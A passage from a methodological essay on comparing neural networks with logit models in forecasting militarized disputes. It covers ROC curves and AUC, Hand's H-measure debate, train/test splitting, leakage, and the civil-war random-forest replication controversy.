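| Logit with chosen curves and products | The same inputs, plus terms a researcher selects | The data contain useful patterns the researcher did not include |
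| Additive model | A flexible curve for each input | Interactions between inputs matter |
| Penalized logit | Many curves and products, with a penalty on large coefficients | The gain needs more than added terms and a penalty |

The order is approximate because an additive model can fit curves that a logit with a few squared terms cannot, while the logit can include products of variables that the additive model excludes. The last column also applies only if both models use the same inputs, since otherwise one may perform better because of better data.

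At a threshold of 0.50, the first two baselines make identical forecasts, because neither ever predicts a dispute. The network only tied with them on accuracy in the test years. The base-rate rule gives every pair the same probability, 4.2% if it uses the training years, so it cannot rank one pair above another. Almost any model that includes contiguity should rank pairs better than this rule, so beating it at ranking is a minimum requirement.

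A simple model based on contiguity and peace years deserves more attention than it usually gets. For high-risk pairs of countries that had a dispute the year before, the 2000 network gave a much higher probability of another dispute than the logit did. In both models the risk falls as peace lasts, but the logit multiplies the odds by the same factor for every additional year of peace, whether that year comes early or late and whether the countries are neighbours or far apart. A small logit with contiguity, a curve for peace years and the product of the two might correctly forecast many of the 14 disputes that the network did. If it did, we would learn from the network's success that recent disputes between neighbours are dangerous, but little about democracy or alliances.

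Later work often used only a standard logit as the baseline. According to *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?*, Ward, Siverson and Cao improved on a fairly standard logit in 2007 with a more elaborate statistical model, but did not compare it directly with the 2000 neural network. Both models have outperformed a standard logit, but those results don't show which of the two is better.

A researcher can add chosen curves and products of variables (interactions) to a logit, which is roughly what de Marchi and colleagues did in their fuller logit. It is hard to decide which ones to add. In *Generalized linear neural network models*, a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, Bob (2025) recalls that Gelman hired him and a colleague in 2010 to work out how to fit regressions with interactions, and wanted a system that would add interactions and curves automatically. Bob calls this a "combinatorial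 nightmare", even with a handful of variables. A network avoids the search by fitting many possible shapes at once, which is the best practical argument for using one. The argument is weaker for a researcher who has a specific hypothesis about two or three interactions and can add them directly.

*Additive model.* Beck and colleagues did test this one in 2000. A generalized additive model replaces each straight-line term of the logit with a smooth curve that it estimates from the data:

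p = Λ(β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)).

In the additive model, for instance, the risk may rise and fall with power asymmetry, but a given level of asymmetry adds the same amount to the sum for neighbours as for distant countries. With the same seven inputs and a threshold of 0.50, the model correctly forecast 50 of the 892 disputes in the training years (5.6%), compared with 226 for the network and none for the logit.

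The additive model also classified 99.9% of the peaceful cases correctly. Because that figure is rounded, the model could have given between 11 and 30 false alarms, so between about 62% and 82% of its warnings were right. In the same years, 73% of the network's warnings were right. The additive model's warnings were therefore about as reliable as the network's, but it gave far fewer of them.

Beck and colleagues take the gap as evidence that interactions matter. They also say that the additive model's probabilities matched observed frequencies only slightly better than the logit's did. The evidence is suggestive, but the 5.6% comes from the training years, where a flexible model has an advantage. The network's own hit rate fell in the test years, and the article gives no test figure for the additive model. The 0.50 threshold also matters, since the additive model may have placed many more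 disputes just below it.

The additive model also supports the network, because its curves for power asymmetry and the similarity of alliances changed direction too, although the effects were much smaller than the network's for high-risk pairs. Beck and colleagues attribute the smaller effects to averaging, since the additive model gives one curve for all pairs, including the many for which these inputs hardly matter. The changes of direction are less likely to be a quirk of the network now that two different methods have found them. They could still be a quirk of the training years, because both methods used the same data.

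*Penalized logit.* This is the comparison most obviously missing from the 2000 article. A penalty on large coefficients is a standard remedy for the unstable estimates that led Beck and colleagues to reject products of inputs, and the network had one while the logit did not. The penalized logit maximizes

Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] − ½α Σ βₕ²,

where α sets the strength of the penalty and the constant is usually exempt. Suppose two terms are almost identical. The data can hardly distinguish coefficients of 5 and −4 from coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5, because both pairs add up to 1. The penalty chooses the second pair, which has much smaller squares and will do less damage if the two terms diverge in a new case.

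With the seven inputs from the 2000 paper, such a logit could include the inputs themselves, all 21 products of two inputs, and squares of the five that are not yes-or-no variables. That makes 34 coefficients including the constant, or about 26 training disputes per coefficient, compared with about 4 per parameter for the network. If the penalized logit matched the network on new data, pairwise interactions and simple curves would account for most of what the network found. If the network clearly did better, that would be much better evidence of the "massive" interactions that Beck and colleagues suspected. King and Zeng's corrections for rare events would not substitute for this test, because they improve a logit's estimates without changing its functional form.

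There is some evidence from a neighbouring field that penalized logits are hard to beat. According to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026), Shinitzky and colleagues (2024) used several machine-learning methods to predict the outcomes of geopolitical events, and a penalized logistic regression had the highest AUC. But their inputs included people's probability forecasts and more than 40 other variables. The result may not carry over to militarized disputes, because the human forecasters may already have combined causes that a network would have to combine from raw data on pairs of countries.

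Beck and colleagues wrote in 2000 that networks should not replace logits in every study and that other researchers might find more economical methods. In their 2004 reply, they likewise recommended networks "or one of the other methods available" that avoid rigid assumptions about functional form. By then the two sides were closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. A logit with well-chosen added terms and a sensible penalty would give each side much of what it wanted.

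### A "failed replication"

The Replication Atlas, an online database run by the Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training (FORRT), matches published findings with later attempts to repeat them. It lists the 2004 critique by de Marchi and colleagues as the only replication of the 2000 study by Beck and colleagues, and gives the outcome as "failed". As evidence, it quotes the sentence from the critique's abstract that networks do not perform substantially better than the other two methods.

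The label adds no new evidence. FORRT's *Explore replication and reproduction evidence* explains that outcomes follow the replicating authors' own account and are not an independent assessment of a study's quality. The recorded outcome is therefore one side's conclusion, and the reply in the same issue of the journal does not affect it. It is also doubtful that the critique counts as a replication. FORRT defines a replication as a study with new data and a reproduction as a re-analysis of the same data. Beck and colleagues say that all three articles used the same data, so the critique looks more like a check on whether the result holds under a different specification.

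De Marchi and colleagues objected that the original logit was too weak a baseline, not that the 2000 models gave different numbers when rerun, as "failed" could also suggest. Even if the network produced the same 14 hits and 14 false alarms on every run, a better logit could still match or outperform it.

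## Drawing a ROC curve and reading the area under it

A forecast table at a single threshold cannot show whether a better logit would match the network. A fairer comparison examines how each model orders dyads by risk across all thresholds. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve does this by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) reduces it to one number, which measures little beyond how well a model ranks dyads.

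### Building the curve

In this example, two of ten dyads will have a dispute in a given year. Two models each rank the ten from most to least risky. Model A ranks the two dyads that will have a dispute 1st and 9th, and model B ranks them 4th and 6th.

A ROC curve starts at a threshold so high that the model gives no warnings. Lowering the threshold adds warnings one dyad at a time, in order down the list. If the next dyad has a dispute, the hit rate rises by one half, because there are two disputes. If it stays at peace, the false-alarm rate rises by one eighth, because there are eight peaceful dyads.

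| Warnings | A: hit rate | A: false-alarm rate | B: hit rate | B: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 12.5% | 0% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 37.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 50% | 62.5% | 100% | 50% |
| 7 | 50% | 75% | 100% | 62.5% |
| 8 | 50% | 87.5% | 100% | 75% |
| 9 | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 87.5% |
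| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A ROC curve plots the hit rate, on the vertical axis, against the false-alarm rate, on the horizontal axis. Model A's curve goes straight up to 50%, runs flat most of the way across, then jumps to 100%. Model B's curve stays at zero until the false-alarm rate reaches 37.5%, then climbs to 100% in two jumps close together. Every ROC curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the model gives no warnings, and ends in the top right, where it warns about every dyad. If a model ordered the dyads at random, its curve would on average follow the diagonal between those corners.

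The area under model A's curve is a rectangle 7/8 wide and 1/2 high plus another 1/8 wide and 1 high, so it is 7/16 + 2/16 = 9/16. The area under model B's curve is (1/8 × 1/2) + (1/2 × 1) = 1/16 + 8/16 = 9/16. Both models have an AUC of 0.5625, a little better than the 0.5 expected from a random order, even though model A's top warning is a hit and model B's first three warnings are false alarms.

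### The area as a share of match-ups

The same 9/16 comes from pairing each dispute with each peaceful dyad and counting how often the model ranks the dispute higher. Two disputes and eight peaceful dyads make 16 pairs. In model A, the dispute in 1st place ranks above all eight peaceful dyads, and the dispute in 9th place ranks above only the dyad in 10th, for a total of 9 pairs. In model B, one dispute ranks above five peaceful dyads and the other above four, which also makes 9.

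The two calculations agree because each peaceful dyad adds a horizontal step 1/8 wide to the curve. The height of the curve at that step is the share of disputes that the model ranks above that dyad, so the area is the average of those shares. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, explained this for medical ratings, where the area is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased person gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. They also noted that the Wilcoxon statistic, a much older measure based on ranks, estimates the same probability.

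With n₁ disputes, n₀ peaceful dyads and half credit for ties, the formula is

AUC = (match-ups won + ½ × match-ups tied) / (n₁ × n₀).

For a given data set, the AUC depends only on the average position of the disputes in the list. Model A ranks the two disputes 1st and 9th, and model B ranks them 4th and 6th. The average is 5th in both cases, so the two models have the same AUC.

Because tied pairs get half credit, a model that gives every dyad the same probability has an AUC of exactly 0.5. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* mistakenly warns that a model that never predicts war would do well by the ROC criterion. Such a model does well on overall accuracy, but its ROC curve has only the two corner points, and the area under the straight line between them is 0.5.

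### Comparing models without a threshold

Suppose model A gives its top-ranked dyad a probability of 0.80, and we divide all ten of its probabilities by ten. At a threshold of 0.50, the original model forecasts a dispute for that dyad, while the altered model forecasts no disputes. But the AUC depends only on the order of the dyads. Dividing by ten doesn't change that order, so every match-up has the same winner and the AUC is still 9/16.

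This is why AUC corrects the unfair comparison at the 0.50 threshold in the 2000 study by Beck and colleagues. Their forecast table gives one point on each model's curve. The network's point is a hit rate of 16.7% at a false-alarm rate of 0.58% (14 of 2,398). The logit's point is the bottom left corner, which is uninformative because every ROC curve includes it.

We cannot infer much about the network's AUC from its single point either. The network flagged 28 dyads, and its AUC depends almost entirely on how it ranked the other 2,454. If all 70 disputes that it missed came next on its list, its AUC would be 0.995. If they were all at the bottom, it would be 0.17, and if everything below the threshold were in random order, it would be about 0.58.

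AUC also helps compare models when neither is better on both error rates. Habtemariam, Lagazio and Marwala (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence for Conflict Management*, compared a neural network with a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups of cases. They tested both on 392 disputes and 26,345 peaceful dyad-years. At the thresholds they used, the network caught 76% of the disputes with a false-alarm rate of 26%, and the support vector machine caught 75% with a false-alarm rate of 21%.

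The network had an AUC of 0.81 and the support vector machine 0.84. The 392 disputes and 26,345 peaceful cases form about 10.3 million pairs of one dispute and one peaceful case, and the support vector machine scored the dispute higher in roughly 310,000 more of them than the network did. The standard errors are needed to judge whether the gap of 0.03 could be due to chance, and they depend far more on the number of disputes than on the number of pairs.

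### False-alarm rates that nobody could act on

*Measuring classifier performance* (Hand 2009) notes that AUC is also the average hit rate over all false-alarm rates, with each rate counting equally. Most of those rates are of no practical use in forecasting disputes. The four test years of the 2000 study had 84 disputes, most of them minor, and 2,398 peaceful dyad-years. A false-alarm rate of 1% therefore means 24 false alarms, 10% means 240, and 50% means 1,199. Rates above 50% get half the weight in the average, even though no government would investigate more than a thousand false alarms to find 84 disputes.

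The partial AUC is the area under the left-hand part of the curve, up to a false-alarm rate that the researcher chooses. With a limit of 25%, which allows two false alarms among the ten dyads, model A has a partial AUC of 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125 and model B has 0. Dividing these areas by the width of the region, 0.25, gives an average hit rate within it of 50% for model A and 0% for model B. A forecaster who can tolerate only a few false alarms should prefer model A, although the two models have the same full AUC.

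Reporting the hit rate at one chosen false-alarm rate is even simpler. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (2004), a practical review for radiologists, recommends that its readers understand both this measure and the partial area. For the 2000 study, it would be useful to know the logit's hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 0.58%, to compare with the network's hit rate of 16.7%.

Both measures use less of the data than the full AUC, so they are less precise. In the test years, the region up to 0.58% contained only 14 of the network's hits, and two or three more or fewer would have changed the result noticeably. The researcher should fix the limit before looking at the curves, because a limit chosen afterwards can favour either model.

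### When the curves cross

The curves for models A and B cross. Model A has the higher hit rate at low false-alarm rates, and model B has the higher hit rate at false-alarm rates between 50% and 87.5%. When curves cross, the model with the larger AUC can be the less useful one. If model B had ranked its disputes 4th and 5th, it would have ranked the dispute higher in 10 of the 16 match-ups. Its AUC would then be 0.625, compared with 0.5625 for model A, but its first three warnings would still be false alarms.

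If one curve is never below another, its model is at least as good at every false-alarm rate, and researchers can choose it without the AUC. But Hand expects curves to cross often in practice, because researchers usually compare models that perform about equally well. He cites a study by Provost and colleagues that compared several methods on ten data sets and found that a single method was best at every false-alarm rate on only one of them. The curves of the network and the logit could easily cross too, since the two models' probabilities differed mainly for the most dangerous dyads. A published comparison of dispute models should therefore include the curves, with the region of low false-alarm rates enlarged.

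### Calibration, base rates and causes

AUC is a poor guide to whether a model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a model's probabilities for the 2,482 test cases add up to 84, the number of disputes that occurred. Dividing each probability by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, but the probabilities would then imply a total of only 8.4 disputes.

Differences in calibration can also mislead researchers who compare groups, because a model can rank the cases in one group better while giving that group worse probabilities. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined predictions of death in hospital for intensive-care patients. The predictions had a noticeably higher AUC for African American patients than for white patients, but were badly calibrated for African American patients and well calibrated for white patients. Flores and colleagues acknowledge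 that the sample was too small to generalize from.

The base rate doesn't affect AUC either, because the formula compares disputes with peaceful cases without using their proportions. But the base rate greatly affects how useful the warnings are. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) describes a hypothetical system that catches 99% of fraudulent card transactions and correctly clears 99% of legitimate ones. Any ROC curve through that point has an AUC of at least 0.98. If one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, 91% of the system's alarms are false. If a system forecast disputes with the same accuracy, 22% of its alarms would be false with disputes as common as in the 2000 test years, and only 1% with equal numbers of disputes and peaceful cases. The AUC would be the same in all three settings, but a precision-recall curve, which plots precision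 against the hit rate, would change.

A high AUC is also no evidence that the inputs cause disputes. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 dyads, 100 have an old territorial quarrel that gives them a 30% chance of a new dispute every year, the other 900 have a 1% chance, and past disputes have no effect on later ones. A model whose only input is whether a dyad had a dispute in the previous five years would still correctly predict 65% of the disputes, with a false-alarm rate of 11% and an AUC of 0.77. But preventing a dispute this year would not reduce next year's risk, because the quarrel would remain.

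### Easy cases

The choice of dyads can change the AUC more than the choice of model does. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.75 among neighbours and major powers. The researcher then adds an equal number of peaceful dyads that are so far apart and so weak that the model ranks them all below every dispute. Disputes win every one of the new match-ups, so the AUC becomes

½ × 1 + ½ × 0.75 = 0.875.

The model is no better at telling apart the dyads that could plausibly fight. At each threshold above the new dyads' probabilities, it gives the same false alarms as before, but the false-alarm rate is half as high because there are twice as many peaceful dyads. If easy cases made up 90% of the peaceful dyads, the AUC would be 0.975. In general, if e is the easy share of the peaceful dyads, the new AUC is e + (1 − e) × the old AUC.

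Easy cases also make models look more alike. If 90% of cases were easy, AUCs of 0.81 and 0.84 would become 0.981 and 0.984, shrinking the gap from 0.03 to 0.003. A reader might conclude that both models are almost perfect and that the choice between them hardly matters, but neither is true for dyads that might realistically have a dispute.

In real data, a few disputes occur between distant, weak countries, and a model will probably rank those low. Suppose that 5% of the disputes in the example are of this kind, and that the model ranks them below all the nearby peaceful dyads but randomly among the distant peaceful ones. The AUC would then be about 0.84 instead of 0.875, still well above 0.75.

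Easy disputes have the same effect as easy peaceful cases. An AUC of 0.75 for new disputes again rises to 0.875 if a researcher also counts the later years of continuing disputes, and those years make up half of the dispute cases and rank above every peaceful dyad.

Habtemariam and colleagues used only politically relevant dyads, so their AUCs of 0.81 and 0.84 come from a fairly hard set of cases. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* forecast which states would start conflicts with which others across the whole international system, without this filter, and peaceful cases vastly outnumbered conflicts. In the ROC plot of its best model, the false-alarm rate was tiny at all but the lowest thresholds, and most of the area lay under a part of the curve that was based on fewer than ten cases.

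AUCs are comparable only when the models forecast the same outcome for the same dyads in the same years. A model with an AUC of 0.95 in a study of all dyads may be worse than one with an AUC of 0.81 in a study of politically relevant dyads. Comparing two published models requires running both on the same set of cases.

### Hand's objection

When the threshold is unknown, researchers often use AUC to choose the model that will lead to the best decisions. Hand argued in 2009 that this is incoherent, because it amounts to weighing false positives against false negatives differently for different models.

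The argument starts from the cost of mistakes. Let c be the cost of a false alarm and 1 − c the cost of a miss, so that c = 0.04 makes a miss 24 times as costly as a false alarm. If π is the base rate, f the false-alarm rate and h the hit rate, the average cost per case is

c(1 − π)f + (1 − c)π(1 − h).

For a model with accurate probabilities, the cheapest policy is to warn whenever the probability is above c. A researcher who does not know c can work out this lowest cost for many values of c and take a weighted average, with more weight on the likelier values. Hand showed that AUC is equivalent to an average of this kind:

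average cost = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC).

But the equation holds only when the values of c are weighted by the distribution of the model's own probabilities. If a tenth of the model's probabilities are near 0.31, then values of c near 0.31 get a tenth of the weight.

The problem becomes clear with two invented models of the same 1,000 dyad-years, which include 40 disputes. Both give accurate probabilities.

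| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 1% for 900 cases, 31% for 100 | 0.5% for 500 cases, 7.5% for 500 |
| Cost of a miss, as a multiple of the cost of a false alarm | 99 (weight 90%) or 2.2 (weight 10%) | 199 (weight 50%) or 12 (weight 50%) |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Comparing the two AUCs means judging model C mostly as if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and model D as if it were either 199 or 12 times as bad. But a missed dispute is equally harmful whichever model missed it. Hand compares this use of AUC to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

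Which model seems better can depend on how misses and false alarms are weighted. For a government that considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a miss has a weight of 0.99 and a false alarm 0.01. The lowest possible weighted total of errors is then 9.6 with model C and 7.1 with model D. Model D is better for that government despite its lower AUC, because it identifies a large group of cases that are very unlikely to become disputes.

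Hand proposed the H-measure, which uses the same weights for every model and measures how much a model reduces the average loss from misclassification compared with a model that cannot separate the two groups. In an example with bank customers, one logistic model had an AUC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038, and another had an AUC of 0.591 and an H of 0.035, so the two measures ranked the models in opposite orders. Both models are weak and the differences are small, so the example shows only that the rankings can differ.

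The default weights in the 2009 article were highest where a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, which is a strange assumption for rare and serious events. Hand and Christoforos Anagnostopoulos revised them in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012). Their *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (2021) explains that the new default puts the most weight on values of c near the base rate. With a base rate of 4%, the most heavily weighted value of c therefore makes a miss 24 times as bad as a false alarm. But the weights are spread so widely that the average value of c is still about 0.35, which makes a miss less than twice as bad. Someone forecasting disputes would do better to choose their own weights, as Hand recommends for anyone with an opinion about how much worse one error is than the other.

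### The replies

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* that Hand's criticism does not affect the ranking interpretation. The chance that a random dispute ranks above a random peaceful case means the same thing for every model, and calculating it requires no assumptions about costs. Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that AUC is a valid measure of how well a model separates two groups, but they object that comparing such pairs is hardly relevant to most decisions, because cases seldom arrive in pairs with one known to be from each group. A foreign ministry, for example, never has to say which of two dyads will have a dispute, knowing that exactly one of them will.

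Flach and colleagues also defended AUC as a measure for decisions. Hand's derivation assumes that users always choose the best threshold for their costs, which they consider too optimistic, since users may not know the best threshold and the best one on old data may not be the best on new data. They assumed instead that the user picks a case at random, uses its probability as the threshold, and is equally likely to face any value of c. On a scale where the two costs add up to 2, the expected cost is then

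2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC) + [π² + (1 − π)²]/2.

This falls steadily as AUC rises, and the weights on costs are the same for every model, so the inconsistency disappears.

The formula makes AUC coherent, but it assumes that users take their thresholds from random cases, which hardly anyone forecasting disputes would do. Such a threshold leads, on average, to warnings about half of all dyads. With a base rate of 4%, moving from a random order to a perfect one would lower the expected loss only from 0.50 to 0.46, because the user would give hundreds of needless warnings in either case.

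Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri argued in *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) that a model has no expected cost until someone decides how to set its threshold. They compared two models on one data set. Naive Bayes, which combines the inputs as if they were unrelated within each group, had an AUC of 0.79, and a decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of questions, had one of 0.67. The table gives their expected costs, so lower numbers are better.

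| How the user sets the threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.50 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At the value of c | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the share of cases flagged depends on c | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Naive Bayes ranked the cases better, but its probabilities were less reliable, so it did worse when the user relied on the probabilities and better when the user relied only on the order. The 2000 comparison of the network with the logit used a fixed threshold of 0.50, as in the top row. At that threshold, the model with the better ranking can easily do worse.

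In *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure ...?*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) agreed that AUC is coherent when the user flags a fixed share of the cases, as in medical screening with limited staff. The probability threshold can then reasonably differ between models. But AUC treats every share as equally likely, as though a clinic were as likely to examine almost everybody as almost nobody. They concluded that AUC is either incoherent or inappropriate for judging classifications. They did not regard partial AUC as an automatic solution, because its coherence depends on how the researcher chooses the region and how the user sets the threshold within it.

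Conflict forecasting is closer to screening than to the situation Hand criticized in 2009. An office with a few analysts can look closely at perhaps 30 dyads a year, whatever probabilities the model gives them, so AUC is not incoherent there. But AUC also depends on how well the model orders the hundreds of dyads that the analysts will never reach. The better model for that office has more disputes among its top 30. A political scientist who wants to know whether a network captures structure that a logit does not needs to compare the order of the whole list, and AUC remains a reasonable measure of that if both models forecast the same cases.

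## Building a fair test set and testing a gap in AUC

Two AUCs are comparable only if both models forecast the same cases. The researcher has to choose those cases and keep them out of the training set. The choice of test cases can change an AUC by far more than the usual gap between a network and a simpler model. Even on a well-chosen test set, a small gap may be due to chance.

### Splitting at random, by dyad or by date

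A researcher can hold out a random sample of dyad-years, every year of certain dyads, or the latest years for all dyads. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 dyads have 40 years of data each. Fifty have a lasting quarrel that gives them a 30% chance of a new dispute every year, and the other 950 have a 1% chance. The model's only input is the distance between the two capitals, which is unrelated to the quarrels. But the distance differs slightly for every dyad, so a flexible model can use it to identify each dyad and learn how often that dyad had disputes in the training set.

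If a random half of the dyad-years goes into the training set, a dyad with a quarrel has about six disputes there, and most other dyads have none. The model can therefore identify the quarrelling dyads almost perfectly, and its AUC on the other half is about 0.79. If the researcher holds out whole dyads instead, the training set contains no data on the test dyads, and the AUC is about 0.5. With a split by date, the AUC depends on how long quarrels last. It is again about 0.79 if they all continue, but about 0.64 if half of them end at the split date and the same number begin in other dyads.

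Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. Leakage usually makes a model look better than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan count dependence between training and test cases as leakage unless the scientific claim is about cases with the same dependence. A forecast of next year's disputes can therefore legitimately use what the model learned about rivalries from past disputes, because a real forecaster knows which countries have clashed before. But accuracy gained this way is poor evidence for a claim about how democracy or trade affects countries in general, which a split by dyad tests better.

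A random split suits neither purpose. Most inputs barely change from one year to the next, so a model may train on a dyad's records for 1975 and 1977 and then be tested on an almost identical record for 1976. A forecaster in 1976 would not have known what happened in 1977. Ordinary cross-validation has the same problem. The researcher divides the data at random into several parts, or folds, and tests a model on each fold after fitting it to the others. *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (2020) warns that dependencies missing from a model can make its cross-validated results too optimistic.

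Splitting by dyad can still leave related disputes in the training and test sets, because dyads share countries and one crisis can produce several disputes at once, as when Iraq faced the Gulf War coalition. If France and Iraq are in the training set for that year and Italy and Iraq are in the test set, the model can learn about the second dispute from the first. A split by date keeps both disputes in the same set unless the crisis spans the split date.

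Later years are usually a harder test because the model can no longer fill gaps between years it was trained on, and because governments, quarrels and the international system change. Blattman and co-authors had this difficulty when they used two decades of detailed data to predict local violence in Colombia and Indonesia one year ahead. Their models reliably found persistent hot spots but were poor at predicting new outbreaks and escalations. A dispute model could have the same weakness and still get a good AUC, since many disputes are between old rivals. Researchers can check for this by calculating a separate AUC for dyads with no dispute in, say, the previous 20 years.

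In 2000, Beck and colleagues split their data by date, which was the right choice for a claim about forecasting. But their test years ended in 1989, so they did not show whether the network would still work after the Cold War. Any single split by date covers only one stretch of history, so a rolling test is more thorough. The researcher fits the model to the years up to 1985 and forecasts 1986, then adds 1986 to the training set and forecasts 1987, and so on.

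### How repeated looks use up a test set

Suppose ten models all have a true AUC of 0.80, and a researcher tests them on 84 disputes and 2,398 peaceful cases, the same numbers as in the test years of the 2000 study. Each measured AUC has a standard error of about 0.03. The models share some of that error because they are tested on the same cases. If the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.4, the best of the ten will score about 0.835 on average. Reporting only that model would make a chance difference of 0.035 look like the result of a better method.

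Choosing inputs, network sizes or thresholds by their results on the test set has the same effect, even if the researcher never fits a model to it. A series of articles also has this effect when each team has read how earlier models did on the same years. Beck and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their network using only the training years. Researchers who use cross-validation can avoid it with a nested procedure, which repeats every choice inside each training fold and uses the held-out fold only for scoring.

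Kapoor and Narayanan recommend going further where possible, by having an impartial third party hold a secret test set and by scoring everyone's models on agreed measures. They acknowledge that research communities that do this can fixate on a single measure. Conflict researchers also get a fresh test set whenever new years of data appear. The 2000 study used data ending in 1989, and the Correlates of War list now runs to 2014, so there are 25 years of disputes that the study did not use.

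### Random forests, logit and civil war

The best-documented case of a gain disappearing comes from research on civil war, but the errors behind it could affect any comparison between a flexible model and a logit. *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset* (Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues, 2016) compared three well-known logits with a random forest. A random forest averages many decision trees, each built from a random sample of the cases using only a few randomly chosen inputs at each branch. The data covered 7,140 country-years, and a civil war began in 116 of them. The forest's AUC was 0.91, and the logits' AUCs were 0.77, 0.80 and 0.82.

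Wang (2018), in a comment on the article, noticed that the area under the forest's published curve was larger than 0.91. It was 0.97 because the article's curves came from models fitted to the whole data set, including the cases they were predicting, while the 0.91 came from ten-fold cross-validation. Wang still considered the improvement over the logits dramatic, and reported an AUC of 0.94 for boosted trees, which are built one after another, each fitted to reduce the errors of the earlier ones.

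In *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About It*, Neunhoeffer and Sternberg (2018) surveyed leading political science journals and found 17 articles that used "cross-validation" to mean a way of tuning a model and 11 that used it to mean a way of estimating a model's error on new data. A researcher who uses one round of cross-validation for both will overestimate the model's performance. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg demonstrated this with simulated data in which 90 inputs had no relationship to the outcome, so the true AUC was 0.5. They got AUCs close to 0.5 with correct procedures, but the AUCs were too high when they balanced the numbers of events and non-events before dividing the data into folds, or when they scored the tuned model on its own training data.

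They then fitted the forest to data from 1945 to 1989 and tested it on 1990 to 2000. They reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about equal to the base rate for a random order. The area was 0.43 on the forest's training data, which is how they believed the 2016 article had scored it, and 0.07 on the later years. They concluded that the forest offered no substantial improvement.

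Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, admitted that their curves were wrong but stood by their findings. They argued that 1989 may be a particularly bad year to split civil-war data, because the end of the Cold War sharply changed the pattern of civil wars. This objection is reasonable but probably explains only a small part of the drop, because Wang's cross-validation did not split the data at 1989 and still gave the forest a precision-recall area of only 0.14. Most of the fall from 0.43 therefore seems to come from no longer scoring the forest on its own training data, although the two analyses also differ in other ways.

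The 2016 article also reported a test on new data from after 2000, in which the forest predicted nine of 20 onsets and the logits predicted none. Both critiques found that the posted code did not run this test. It randomly drew 737 of the forest's probabilities for the old data and matched them with the new cases. Muchlinski and colleagues explained that a member of their team had posted the wrong files and later lost parts of the originals. They rebuilt the analysis and got similar results.

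But the rebuilt analysis had another flaw, which neither critique had noticed. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, an early draft of Kapoor and Narayanan's work on leakage (2021), reports that more than 95% of the values in the new test set were missing, and that 70 of the 90 inputs were missing for every case. Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in these values with a program that they ran on the training and test sets together, including the test outcomes.

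For example, suppose that economic growth averages 3% in peaceful training cases and −1% in those with a war. If growth is missing for a test case, a program that uses the outcome to fill in missing data will enter a value near −1% if the country had a war and near 3% if it didn't. The forest can then predict the test outcomes from values that the program based on those same outcomes.

Two other studies, including Wang's comment, reused the data set in which Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in missing values. A fourth study had a different problem, because its inputs included variables from other data sets that recorded civil wars and so contained the outcome in a slightly different form. Once Kapoor and Narayanan removed those variables, none of that study's models did better than a rule that forecast the same outcome as the year before.

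Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 studies of civil-war prediction that had a separate test set and shared their complete code and data. They found errors in four, the only four that claimed flexible models were better than logit. After they corrected the errors, the flexible models had no advantage in three of the studies and a very small one in Wang's.

| Result | Before correction | After correction |
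|---|---|---|
| AUC of the random forest, as Wang recalculated it | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Lead in AUC of flexible models over logit in Wang's comment, as Kapoor and Narayanan recalculated it | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Precision-recall area of the random forest, as Neunhoeffer and Sternberg recalculated it | 0.43 | 0.07 |

The forest kept most of its lead after the first correction, because cross-validation cannot remove information already in the data. The lead nearly disappeared only when Kapoor and Narayanan handled the missing values properly. Leakage also affected the logits, but flexible models fit spurious patterns more easily, so such errors tend to favour them in comparisons.

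The civil-war exchange casts more doubt on gains from random splits than on the neural network's hits in the 2000 study. It doesn't show that those hits were spurious, because that study forecast a different outcome, split its data by date and used the test years only once.

### A gap of 0.03 in forecasts of disputes

Habtemariam and colleagues compared a neural network with a support vector machine on 27,737 politically relevant dyad-years from 1946 to 1992, including 892 dispute onsets. They trained both models on 500 disputes and 500 peaceful cases, chosen at random, and tested them on the remaining 392 disputes and 26,345 peaceful cases. They were right to balance only the training set, because the test set kept its large majority of peaceful cases. On those 26,737 test cases, the network had an AUC of 0.81 and the support vector machine 0.84.

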